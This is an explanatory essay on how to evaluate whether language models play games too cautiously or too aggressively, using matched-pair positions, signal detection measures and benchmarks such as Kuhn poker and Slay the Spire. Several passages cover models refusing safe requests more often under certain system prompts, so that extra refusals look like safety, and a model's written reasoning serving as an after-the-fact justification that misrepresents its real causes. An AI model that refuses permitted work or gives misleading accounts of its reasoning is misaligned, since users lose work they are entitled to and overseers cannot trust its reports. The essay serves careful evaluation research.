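A bad move against a particular opponent may come from a wrong prediction or from failing to act on a correct one. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured both in 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that always made the same move. A win earned one point and a loss cost one, so choosing at random has a regret of one point per round on average.

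| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The language models almost always predicted the opponent's next move correctly, but often failed to play the move that beats it. These models are old, so the figures can't be used to judge current ones. But the comparison works for any model, because it measures prediction and response separately.

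The opposite case is a model that acts on beliefs it has little reason to hold. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play sessions of 100 hands of Texas hold'em. Some agents could keep notes on their opponents. Agents with both notes and poker advice followed a standard policy for starting hands 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents with the advice but no notes. Lin and Hou interpret the difference as deliberate exploitation of the opponents' habits. But only 55.4% of the 56 labels the agents gave their opponents pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. Since every player was a copy of the same model, there may have been few differences to exploit. An evaluator therefore has to check the belief behind a departure from standard policy to tell whether it is a mistake or a clever adaptation.

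### When a habit counts as a disposition

A model that always checks may be ignoring its cards rather than playing cautiously. Kingston and colleagues tested for this with Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, in results from November 2026. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the equilibrium policy varied its move with the situation. In 10 of those, the model made the same move whenever it had the same options. In Kuhn poker, OLMo's moves did not depend on its card.

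Even this habit depended on the set-up. With an earlier version of the prompt, OLMo did respond to its card in most Kuhn poker decisions. The researchers had also set the models to always give their most likely answer. When they allowed a little randomness, the number of combinations, out of 46, in which the model never varied its move fell from 16 to 5. They recommend checking any result at a second setting before treating it as a property of the model.

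The language of the prompt can also matter. *Skill Issue* (2026) compares the play of small models across languages. In Kuhn poker, Google's Gemma almost never bluffed with the Jack, which the study calls conservative. But Gemma bet with the Queen in 41.6% of its opportunities in Malay and 63.3% in Hebrew, although no equilibrium policy makes the first bet with the Queen. Gemma was too passive with the Jack and too aggressive with the Queen, so "conservative" is a poor description of its play as a whole.

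### Three flaws in models' poker reasoning

Dai, Lin and colleagues looked for recurring causes of bad play in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. The study covers eight models from 2024 and 2025, which played Leduc hold'em and limit Texas hold'em against conventional programs. Leduc hold'em uses a six-card deck, with one private card per player and one shared card. Limit Texas hold'em has fixed bet sizes.

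All eight models lost to the equilibrium-based program in both games. The other results are less certain, because each pairing played only 100 games. In limit hold'em, for example, o4-mini won 111 chips from one program, but a single game can be worth up to 99 chips.

Dai and colleagues then read the models' reasoning and identified three flaws:

- **Rules of thumb.** The models relied on surface impressions when they needed to work out what the opponent might hold and what each move was worth.
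- **Factual errors.** GPT-4o called a king and a ten of different suits weak and preferred to fold, although the hand wins about 60% of the time.
- **A gap between knowing and doing.** Qwen2.5-3B wrote that a ten and a three were a weak hand and that folding was best, and then raised.

To measure how common the flaws were, they had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 pieces of reasoning per model on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means free of the flaw. The table shows some of the grades for Leduc hold'em.

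| Model | Game-theoretic reasoning | Factual accuracy | Move matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after poker training | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

The untrained models got their highest grade every time for matching their moves to their reasoning, so the gap between knowing and doing was the smallest of the three problems. They mostly did what their reasoning recommended, but the reasoning was often wrong.

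The grades need caution, partly because GPT-4.1-mini graded its own reasoning as well as that of the other models. To validate the grader, Dai and colleagues tested it on 20 examples of professional-style reasoning that they had prepared with GPT-5, and it gave all of them full marks. This shows that the grader recognises polished reasoning, but not that it catches subtle errors as a human expert would.

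In one experiment, training made a model's reasoning sound professional much faster than it improved the model's play. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning and then rewarded it for moves that a solver rated highly. Its grade for game-theoretic reasoning doubled to almost full marks, but its factual accuracy barely improved. Over 100 games of Leduc hold'em, its loss to the equilibrium program fell from 68.5 chips to 34.

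They then trained the same model to consult a solver during play. Its losses to the equilibrium-based programs fell to three chips in Leduc hold'em and five in limit hold'em, and its reasoning scored nearly full marks. But the solver supplied the recommended move along with the odds, so the model could do well by copying the move. The tool is therefore good for improving play, but the improvement is poor evidence of what caused the earlier mistakes. To test whether bad arithmetic caused a mistake, an evaluator should supply only the odds and let the model choose the move.

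### How far written reasoning can explain a move

A model's written reasoning is good evidence of some causes of its moves. If a model writes that it holds a king and a queen when it holds a seven and a four, it has clearly misread its hand, and the text it then uses to pick a move includes that error. Written reasoning is weaker evidence of motive. Kingston and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model's explanation can misrepresent what produced its answer and may be a justification after the fact.

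A model's internal activity can also contain information that is missing from its answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared three open models' answers about hidden facts, such as an opponent's habits, with simple statistical readouts of the models' internal activity. The readouts were more accurate in four of five tasks. In repeated games with two choices per round, acting on the readouts would have earned the models more in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play.

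A model that states a wrong belief may therefore still have the right information internally, though that information may not guide its moves. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent, play shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The prompt in these games asked for a single-letter answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before they move.

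Kingston and colleagues compared models' moves with their stated beliefs by asking for a move at each decision, and then asking separately what the opponent held. The moves were best responses to the stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. In the games where the models responded to the situation, Qwen was 19 percentage points above chance, Mistral was 17 above, and OLMo was four below. Some of the mismatch may come from the wording of the questions, because only the belief question included an instruction to assume an opponent without weaknesses.

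An evaluator can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose a model holding the Jack checks and writes that it didn't bluff because this opponent calls too often. The evaluator can replay the hand with a record in which the opponent folds every Queen. If the model now bets, the result supports its explanation. If it still checks and gives a new reason, its belief about the opponent probably didn't decide the original move.

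## Designing a test in which aggression is sometimes the better strategy

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 positions from a war game, and attacking would be a mistake in every one. The model holds back in 90 of them. This doesn't establish that it has good judgement, because a script that never attacks would hold back in all 100. Positions like these show how often a model holds back, but not whether it would attack when attacking is better.

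The test therefore also needs positions in which holding back is the mistake. The cleanest way to build them is in **matched pairs**, two versions of one situation that differ in a single respect, with caution better in one and aggression better in the other. A model that always makes the same move gets one of the two wrong. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player holding the Jack should check against an opponent who calls every bet, but should bet against one who folds every Queen.

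### When an attack is worth the risk

Consider one decision in a game that counts points. An attack succeeds with probability p and gains G points. Otherwise it fails and loses L points. Holding is worth W points. Attacking is better when its average result exceeds the value of holding:

pG − (1 − p)L > W.

Suppose G is 6, L is 4 and p is 0.4. Attacking then has an expected value of zero, because the average gain from successes and the average loss from failures are both 2.4 points. The player should hold if holding earns one point (W = 1) and attack if holding loses one point (W = −1), perhaps because the army is running out of food. The wrong choice has a regret of one point in both cases, so the pair penalizes rashness and timidity equally.

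A model could pass this pair by attacking whenever holding loses points, without weighing the odds. The evaluator should therefore add pairs that keep W at 1 and change p. At p = 0.6 the attack is worth two points, so attacking is now better by one point.

The value of holding includes whatever the player can do later. Suppose waiting loses the player one point but raises the chance of a successful attack next turn to 70%. Waiting is then worth −1 + 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 2 points, so it beats an immediate attack. An evaluator who counted only the lost point would mark a patient player as timid. The simplest way to avoid this error is to end the game after the decision.

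### A pair from the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a different kind of pair, in which the drawback of aggression is retaliation. The payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 3 for mutual cooperation (R), 1 for mutual defection (P) and 0 for cooperating against a defector (S). After each round, the game continues with probability δ. The opponent plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

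A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, for an average total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once earns T in the first round. The opponent then defects for good, so the player's best reply is to keep defecting for P:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as much when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives

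δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.25, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns 5.33. At δ = 0.625, cooperating earns 8 and defecting earns 6.67. Choosing the wrong strategy loses 1.33 points in both versions. The threshold depends on the payoffs, so an evaluator can change the payoffs to stop a model from relying on a remembered threshold. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) derives a threshold of 0.4 for a version in which mutual defection earns nothing, and 0.25 for a game in which a seller can cheat a buyer with low-quality goods.

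Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, gave people a test of this kind. Participants knew they faced a computer playing grim trigger, and the threshold was again 0.5. They played four games at each of six continuation probabilities (δ), four below the threshold and two above it. Duffy and colleagues chose these values so that always cooperating and always defecting earned the same on average. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, so people responded to the probability. But they cooperated in 48% of first rounds overall, although the best policy was to cooperate in 33%.

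Experience also affects how strongly players respond to δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 studies of human players and estimates that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game, but by 61 points in their fifteenth. If a harness starts every game with an empty conversation, the model plays each game as if it were its first. To test whether the model can learn good judgement, an evaluator has to let it see the results of earlier games.

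### Scoring two models that look equally careful

Two hypothetical models, one responsive and one passive, both attack 10% of the time when holding is better. When attacking is better, the responsive model attacks 80% of the time and the passive model 15%. The table compares them with a script that never attacks.

| Measure | Responsive model | Passive model | Script that never attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
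| Correct when holding is better | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Correct when attacking is better | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Score on a balanced set | 85% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Matched pairs with both answers correct | 72% | 13.5% | 0% |

On positions that reward restraint, the two models tie and the script beats them both. On a balanced set, the responsive model is far ahead. The last row gives the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, assuming its two answers are independent. This measure penalizes fixed habits most, since a script that always attacks would also get zero. A player choosing at random would get 25%.

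The balanced score depends on having equal numbers of positions that favour attacking and holding. If 80% of the positions favoured holding, the passive model would score 75%. Evaluators should therefore publish the two error rates separately. When one kind of error does more harm to a player's position than the other, they should also report the average regret.

The passive model attacks in 15% of the positions where it should and 10% of those where it shouldn't. A test would need about 680 positions of each kind to detect a difference this small four times out of five. The responsive model's larger difference would be obvious after a few dozen.

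### Separating judgement from readiness to attack

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates two reasons for a wrong decision. A player may be unable to tell good opportunities from bad ones, or may be able to but demand too much evidence before attacking. The theory assumes that each position gives the player a noisy impression of how promising an attack is, and that the player attacks when the strength of that impression passes a threshold. **Sensitivity** (d′) is the distance between the average impressions from good and bad opportunities, measured in units of the impressions' spread. **Bias** (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

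Let H be the share of good opportunities on which the player attacks and F the share of bad ones. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A positive c means that the player leans towards holding.

The responsive model has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and a bias of 0.22. The passive model has a d′ of −1.04 + 1.28, or about 0.25, and a bias of 1.16. The passive model is reluctant to attack, but its low sensitivity is the larger problem, because even an ideal threshold would raise its balanced score only to about 55%.

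A model that attacks on 42% of good opportunities and 1% of bad ones has a bias of about 1.3, close to the passive model's, but a sensitivity of 2.1. It distinguishes good opportunities from bad ones but doesn't attack on many of the good ones, so an instruction to take more risks could raise its balanced score from about 70% to 86%.

The distinction matters for real models too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to use a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Gemma needs to use the tool more often and Phi less often, but their accuracy scores don't show this difference.

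Dong and colleagues also built a test with a graded scale. In one example, the model must decide whether to use a humidifier in a room that may be very dry or dangerously wet. A rule calculates how much the tool would help or harm, and the researchers plot how often the model answers yes at each value. A steeper curve means higher sensitivity, and the value where it crosses 50% shows the bias. In a game, the margin pG − (1 − p)L − W can serve as the scale. With G = 6, L = 4 and W = 1, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the margin from −3 to +3 points. If a model starts attacking more than half the time only at p = 0.7, its threshold is a margin of two points, when any positive margin should be enough.

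Like other propensities, bias depends on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports on models judging whether texts were written by AI. When the share of AI texts stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 80%, the models' bias moved by 1.19 on average and their sensitivity by only 0.14. Any hint about how often attacks succeed should therefore be the same in every prompt, unless evaluators are varying it deliberately.

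*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested whether 13 models refused unsafe requests. Every model was readier to refuse when its instructions stressed refusal than when they stressed answering, but the instructions had little consistent effect on its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. On a test made up only of unsafe requests, the extra refusals would have looked like an improvement in safety, just as never attacking looks like good play in a game where aggression is never the better strategy.

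If a model never attacks, z is infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth apply a small standard correction to rates of zero and one. The formulas assume that impressions of good and bad opportunities vary equally. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found that this assumption failed for all of them. When it fails, a change in threshold alone can alter d′, which is another reason to publish the raw rates.

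### Telling the same game as war, trade and a puzzle

A model may avoid a risky move because the odds are poor or because the move is described as an "attack". The evaluator can test which by presenting the same decision in different stories. In each row of this table, the risky move has a 40% chance of gaining six points and otherwise loses four.

| Story | Risky move | Safe move when caution is better | Safe move when risk is better |
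|---|---|---|---|
| War | Storm the fort | Stay in camp and gain 1 | Stay in camp and lose 1 to hunger |
| Trade | Enter a rival's market | Stay at home and gain 1 | Stay at home and lose 1 to rising rent |
| Abstract puzzle | Choose X | Choose Y and gain 1 | Choose Y and lose 1 |

A model that judges the odds should take the risk only in the last column, whichever story it is given. If it takes the risk in the puzzle but never storms the fort, its restraint comes from the military setting. The evaluator should also swap the order and labels of the moves. Dong and colleagues reversed their question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for the word "no" explained most of the apparent reluctance to act.

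*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) separates the effect of a game's payoffs from the effect of the setting in which it is described. Its four games rearrange the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2. Whatever the other player does, defecting is the better move in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating is the better move in the prisoner's delight. In Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, the better move depends on the other player's choice. Each game appeared in five settings, including a meeting between two chief executives and a conversation between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 each played every combination of game and setting 300 times, one round at a time.

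Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates for two of the settings off the published charts. The two games in which one move is always better form a matched pair:

| Model and setting | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the prisoner's delight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, business | 9% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5, friends | 32% | 43% |
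| GPT-4, business | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, friends | 99% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2, business | 3% | 86% |
| LLaMa-2, friends | 91% | 100% |

GPT-4 played both games perfectly when they were presented as a business meeting, but it cooperated almost every time in both when they were presented as an interaction between friends. Testing with only one of these stories would have made its judgement look either excellent or absent. The models are old, but the test design is still useful.

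GPT-3.5's choices changed least between the two stories, but Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn against treating such stability as skill. Its choices were stable partly because they depended little on the game, and it usually defected even when cooperating always had the higher payoff. Changing the story is informative only if the evaluator also changes the payoffs and checks that the model's choices change in response.

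### Stating the objective and choosing the opponent

GPT-4 may also have cooperated in the game between friends because the story changed its objective, in which case cooperating was not a mistake. When Lorè and Heydari asked for its reasons, its answer mentioned a shared goal of benefiting the friendship. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reduces this problem by ending each version of its prisoner's dilemma with an instruction to maximise one's own total points, including both the version with the plain words "cooperate" and "defect" and the one with "exploit them" in place of "defect".

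Changing the objective can also reverse the right answer, even when the story stays the same, as in the last hand of a Kuhn poker match. The prompt therefore has to state whether the model should maximise its points or only try to win the match, and the evaluator has to score the model by that objective.

Changing only the opponent produces more pairs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.6, constant cooperation against grim trigger earns 7.5 points and defecting earns 6.5. Constant cooperation also earns 7.5 against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.8. The better opening move is therefore to cooperate against grim trigger and defect against tit-for-tat.

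The prompt has to describe the opponent's policy or give the model enough earlier games to learn it. Otherwise, cooperation is not clearly the cautious choice. Suppose δ is 0.625 and the opponent plays either grim trigger or constant defection. Starting with cooperation and defecting after the opponent does is better than always defecting only if the chance of grim trigger is above 43%. A model that defects against an opponent whose policy it doesn't know may be protecting itself, so the evaluator should not score that defection as aggression.

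### Confirming the better move in larger games

The evaluator has to confirm the answer key before testing a model. If a solver provides the key, the solver has to use the same rules and payoffs that the models face. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's original bluffing target was based on the wrong payoffs, and an opponent could have won about 1.05 points per round from a player who followed it.

Without a solver, the evaluator has to rely on replays. In the attack example, results swing between +6 and −4, so confirming a one-point difference takes about 190 simulated attacks. The evaluator should drop any pair for which the better move changes with the strength of the simulated players.

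Larger games make it hard to change a single feature. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGAMEBENCH*, tried to separate strategic demands in Beyond All Reason, a war game with hundreds of kinds of units. They built five short games around resource management, defence on several fronts, an assault on a fortified base, cooperation with an ally and defence against waves of attackers. The game pauses while the model thinks, so slow answers do not look like passivity. Each model played 30 times at each of three difficulty levels. These are some of the win rates at the middle level:

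| Model | Base assault | Defence on several fronts | Defence against waves | Full game, one against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 47% | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| Grok 4.6 | 57% | 13% | 10% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37% | 47% | 0% | 13% |

Grok's lead over Gemini in the assault is only three wins out of 30, which could easily be luck. Its weakness in defence is much clearer. The full game shows that Grok is weaker, but not that its weakness is in defence.

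Kim and colleagues caution that each short game emphasises one demand without isolating it. The assault and the defence also differ in maps, objectives and how much the player can see. More importantly, the task specifies whether to attack or defend, so the results measure skill at each, not judgement in choosing between them. An evaluator could use the same software to build a matched pair of games, giving the model the same army near a weakly defended base in one and a strongly defended base in the other. The model would then decide whether to attack or defend in each.

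### Games without an opponent

Even with a clear objective, a model may play less aggressively to avoid harming the other player. Telling the model that its opponent is a computer helps, which is partly why Duffy and colleagues used one. A single-player game removes the concern entirely. The attack example works equally well as a choice between exploring a cave and staying outside, with the same odds and points.

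If the model explores the cave when the odds are good but will not attack a rival on the same terms, it is reacting to the rival or to the language of conflict. If it also stays out of the cave, it may be averse to risk in general or bad at the arithmetic, and asking it about the two averages would show which. Slay the Spire offers a more complex version of this test, since a player often has to choose between attacking a monster and blocking its next blow. The evaluator would still need to simulate the rest of the fight to know which choice is better.

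### Could the test make models more aggressive?

Models may learn to attack from a test that rewards attacks, depending on how developers use the scores. A balanced score does not reward aggression as such, because always attacking earns 50%, the same as never attacking, and zero on matched pairs. Running the test does not change a model either, but developers often train on the kinds of task they measure, and choosing between versions of a model by their scores is itself a mild form of training.

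Dong and colleagues trained four small open models on correct answers about when to use a tool. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 percentage points. All four models had been too reluctant to act, and the training also brought their thresholds for acting close to neutral. Training on balanced examples can make a cautious model more likely to act, as the objection predicts, but here it also improved the models' judgement.

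In a separate, more concerning experiment, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. The greater readiness carried over to six other benchmarks, while sensitivity stayed about the same. Accuracy usually fell on benchmarks where the model had already been too ready to act. Training on correct answers improved judgement, but that improvement did not carry over reliably. These were small models answering questions about tools, and none was learning to attack an opponent. Still, the results suggest that a readiness to act, if rewarded for its own sake, could spread further than good judgement does.

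A test that only rewards restraint has the same problem in reverse, because developers who use it to select models will favour those that never act. Leaving attacks out of the test therefore doesn't avoid the risk. Evaluators can reduce it by keeping the test positions private and out of training data, and by publishing the rate of wrong attacks next to the rate of right ones. If a new version of a model scores higher only because it attacks more often everywhere, both rates will rise.

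## What existing games show about cautious and aggressive play

Several studies report that language models play too safely or too aggressively. This finding is evidence of bad judgement only if someone has worked out the better strategy independently of the model's choices. A model that loses after a cautious move may have picked the best move and been unlucky.

### How caution can lose a run of Slay the Spire

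Slay the Spire and its 2026 sequel, Slay the Spire 2, are single-player card games. The player begins each attempt, called a run, with a small, weak deck and fights through three acts, each ending with a boss. Some cards damage enemies and others block their attacks. Between fights, the player chooses a route and can add, remove or upgrade cards. Some routes lead to tougher enemies, called elites, that drop items with permanent benefits. Difficulty settings, called Ascension levels, go up to 20 in the original and 10 in the sequel.

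*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) presents a program that plays the sequel. The paper notes that choices that help a player survive the next few fights often hurt the run as a whole. The final bosses have so much health that the player needs a deck whose damage grows during a fight, and that deck is often different from the one that does well early on.

The choice is clearest at a rest site, where the player can recover health or upgrade a card. Suppose that resting gives a healthy player a 95% chance of reaching the final bosses and a 30% chance of then beating them, while upgrading a card lowers the first chance to 80% but raises the second to 40%. The player would win 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of runs by resting and 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% by upgrading, so upgrading is the better choice even though it makes an early death four times as likely.

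If the player is instead badly hurt, the chance of reaching the final bosses might be 90% after resting and only 60% after upgrading. Resting then wins 27% of runs and upgrading wins 24%, so resting is better. The two situations are a matched pair, differing only in the player's health. A model that always rests gets the first one wrong, and its mistake shows up many fights later, as a loss to a boss.

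### Late deaths in SpireBench

Lowe and Keemink's *SpireBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on the original game at Ascension 20, the highest difficulty. According to Chen, Yu and Komiyama's summary, the frontier models matched the average human player but remained far behind experts. In the headline of a Japanese news report on the study, *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, Fujiwara (2026) writes that the models struggle in the second half of the game and die from putting safety first.

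The rest-site example shows how this could happen, but late deaths are weak evidence for it, because strong players die late too. AlphaDefect, which has a separate neural network for each of six characters, won 62% to 77% of its runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, depending on the character. Even so, 47% to 68% of each network's losses came in the last two boss fights. The hardest fights come at the end, so players good enough to reach them lose most often there.

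A single death is even weaker evidence. Chen, Yu and Komiyama compared 15 saved versions of one network, all with about the same overall win rate, on the same 1,000 starting conditions. In 783 of them, some versions won and others lost. The runs usually diverged at a decision where two moves looked almost equally good, often in an early fight. Someone who watched only a losing run could easily blame the defeat on whichever cautious move came before it.

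To show that models die from playing too safely, an evaluator has to go back to the cautious decisions and check whether the riskier options would have won more often. These decisions include resting, avoiding an elite, blocking when an attack would end the fight sooner, and saving a potion that would help now. A model could be too cautious in some of these and too reckless in others, so the evaluator should test each kind separately.

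### The drop from the easiest to the hardest setting

SpireClimb, the Epoch AI benchmark behind Chen's October 2026 report, compares models across difficulty levels. The table lists the SpireClimb results that Chen, Yu and Komiyama cite.

| Game and setting | Best language models | Top human players |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Ascension 0 | Up to 98% of runs won | – |
| Original, Ascension 20, with an extra final boss called the Heart | At most 20% | At least 80% |
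| Sequel, Ascension 10 | Up to 35% | At least 80% |

The best models are not weak by ordinary standards. In later versions of the sequel, human players of all skill levels won only 11% to 20% of the Ascension 10 runs they uploaded to a statistics site.

Too much caution could explain part of the drop from 98% to 20%. A player who gives up some strength for extra health can probably still win at the easiest setting but may lose at the hardest. However, a model that miscalculates damage or picks cards that don't work together would also do much worse at the hardest setting.

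Another program's results help rule out bad luck as the main cause. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that learned the original game by playing about 13.8 million games on a desktop computer over a month. Playing only the Ironclad, it won 90 of 100 runs at Ascension 20 with the Heart (95% confidence interval about 83% to 94%). It won these runs without knowing in advance which cards it would draw, so a strong enough player can win most Ironclad runs at this level.

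If the other characters are similar, most of the language models' losses at this setting come from poor decisions. The comparison doesn't show whether those decisions were too cautious or too aggressive. An evaluator could find out by using Amber Eye to score the models' choices, as Stockfish is used in chess. But the engine also makes mistakes. 8e9f notes that in one of the 100 sample runs, the engine preserved its resources badly and made a weak position worse.

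### Was the deck or the play at fault?

A player may lose to the final bosses because the deck was too weak, the player fought badly, or the cards came in an unlucky order. Chen, Yu and Komiyama tried to separate these causes for their network, which plays a character called the Defect. The network is not a language model, but the same method would work for one.

In 1,500 test runs, the Defect network lost 241 times to one of the last two bosses. The researchers returned to the position just before the first of these two fights in each lost run. They kept the deck, health and items the same but drew new random events, such as the order of the cards. Then three players tried to win both fights:

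| Player | Both fights won, out of 241 |
|---|---|
| The network by itself | 98 (40.7%) |
| The network, looking ahead with only the information a player has | 112 (46.5%) |
| A solver that knew all the random events in advance | 191 (79.3%) |

The first row helps to separate luck from the state of the run. In the original 1,500 runs, the network won both fights about 83% of the times it reached them. If all the positions had been equally strong and only luck had decided the losses, it should have won about 83% of the replays too. With new random events, it won only two in five, so the positions it lost from were weaker than usual in deck, health or items, but still winnable.

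The solver showed that most of these positions could be won, but it knew which card would come next, so its result doesn't show that the network should have won them. Regret is based only on what the player could know, so Chen, Yu and Komiyama don't treat the gap between the solver and the network as a measure of bad play. Looking ahead without hidden information won only 14 more of the 241 replays.

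They also tried five ways to improve deck building during the Defect's training, including a reward for deck value and a push towards recognised types of deck. None raised the win rate, and forcing the network to build a particular type lowered it by 6 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that changing the deck offered no easy improvement, although a better method might still find one.

Another way to separate the two is to have one player build the deck and another fight the battles. Spire Mentor, a program for the sequel, already splits the work this way, with neural networks that choose cards and a route and a search that examines thousands of possible continuations before each move in battle. An evaluator could have a language model build the deck and Spire Mentor's search play the battles. If the win rate rose sharply, the model's main weakness would be in combat.

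The evaluator would need to run every combination in the same software. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, ran Spire Mentor in their own version of the game, where it won 8.8% of runs, compared with the 14.0% its developer had measured. They report that the developer's version gave players rewards after the first of the two final bosses. A rule difference this small could easily hide the effect of a better deck.

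### What it would take to test a cautious choice

None of these experiments compares a cautious choice with a risky one, but an evaluator could do so with the same replay method. A program would start from a rest site and play many runs after resting and many after upgrading, with new random events each time.

In the example with the healthy player, the two choices win 28.5% and 32% of runs. Detecting a difference that small four times out of five takes about 2,700 runs of each choice. That many runs would be very expensive with a language model but feasible with a fast program. AlphaDefect's training system processed 5,000 to 10,000 decisions a second, and a complete run takes about 800, so all 5,400 runs would take less than 15 minutes.

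The better choice may differ for a language model. AlphaDefect can risk entering a fight with little health because it fights well. A model that takes more damage than it should may be right to rest more often, and teaching it to take more risks would make its results worse. The evaluator should therefore repeat the most important comparisons with the model itself playing on after each choice, even if the sample is smaller.

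Measuring progress by how far a run gets can also mislead evaluators. In the rest-site example, the player who rests is more likely to reach the final bosses but less likely to win, so a score based on the number of rooms survived would favour the worse choice. Chen, Yu and Komiyama saw a similar gap between getting far and winning when they removed the identities of individual cards, items and enemies from one network's input and continued training it. The network still reached the third act in 31% of its runs, but it won none of 1,000.

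Playing style can also mislead. As it trained, the network for a character called the Silent almost stopped using decks built around shivs, which are small, quick attacks. A second network, which practised partly from positions in human players' runs, used both shivs and poison, which does its damage over several turns. The second network won 72.7% of its runs and the first won 71.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The first network lost few wins, if any, by avoiding shivs, though someone might interpret that preference as patience.

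Caution can also affect how much a player experiments. In Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI reserves 80% of the runs for learning. Agents still tried few of the 32 broad types of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

### Cooperation in short games

In games between players, caution is easier to judge when the payoffs are simple enough to calculate. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small and are now old. After each round, the game had a fixed chance of ending, which was 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament.

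The better strategy against grim trigger also depends on this probability. Cooperating is better when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, and defecting is better when it is 75%.

In the short games, defecting in the first round is better against any opponent that opens with cooperation, however harshly it retaliates. Defection earns five points instead of three, a gain of two, and on average only a third of a round follows. A player who keeps defecting gets at least one point per round and nobody can get more than five, so retaliation can reduce the player's later score by at most 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 points on average.

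In the tournament with the shortest games, OpenAI's models cooperated in about 96% of their moves and Google's in about 2%. Judged by points, OpenAI's models were far too cautious, because the other player would rarely have had time to retaliate if they had defected. Google's models were right to defect against cooperative opponents, and they defected more as the games got shorter, so they were at least partly responding to how likely the game was to continue.

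This is fairly strong evidence of misplaced caution, because anyone can calculate the better strategy from the payoffs. It doesn't show why the models cooperated. They may have failed to work out how short the games were, or given weight to the other player's score. An evaluator could test the first explanation by stating the expected number of rounds, and the second by telling the models that their opponent is a simple program.

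### Defensive poker bots

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker programs and improve them over five stages. The programs then played one another in six-player tournaments, and Claude 4 Sonnet's came first. The best models' programs generally had balanced or aggressive styles, while those of lower-ranked models were more defensive.

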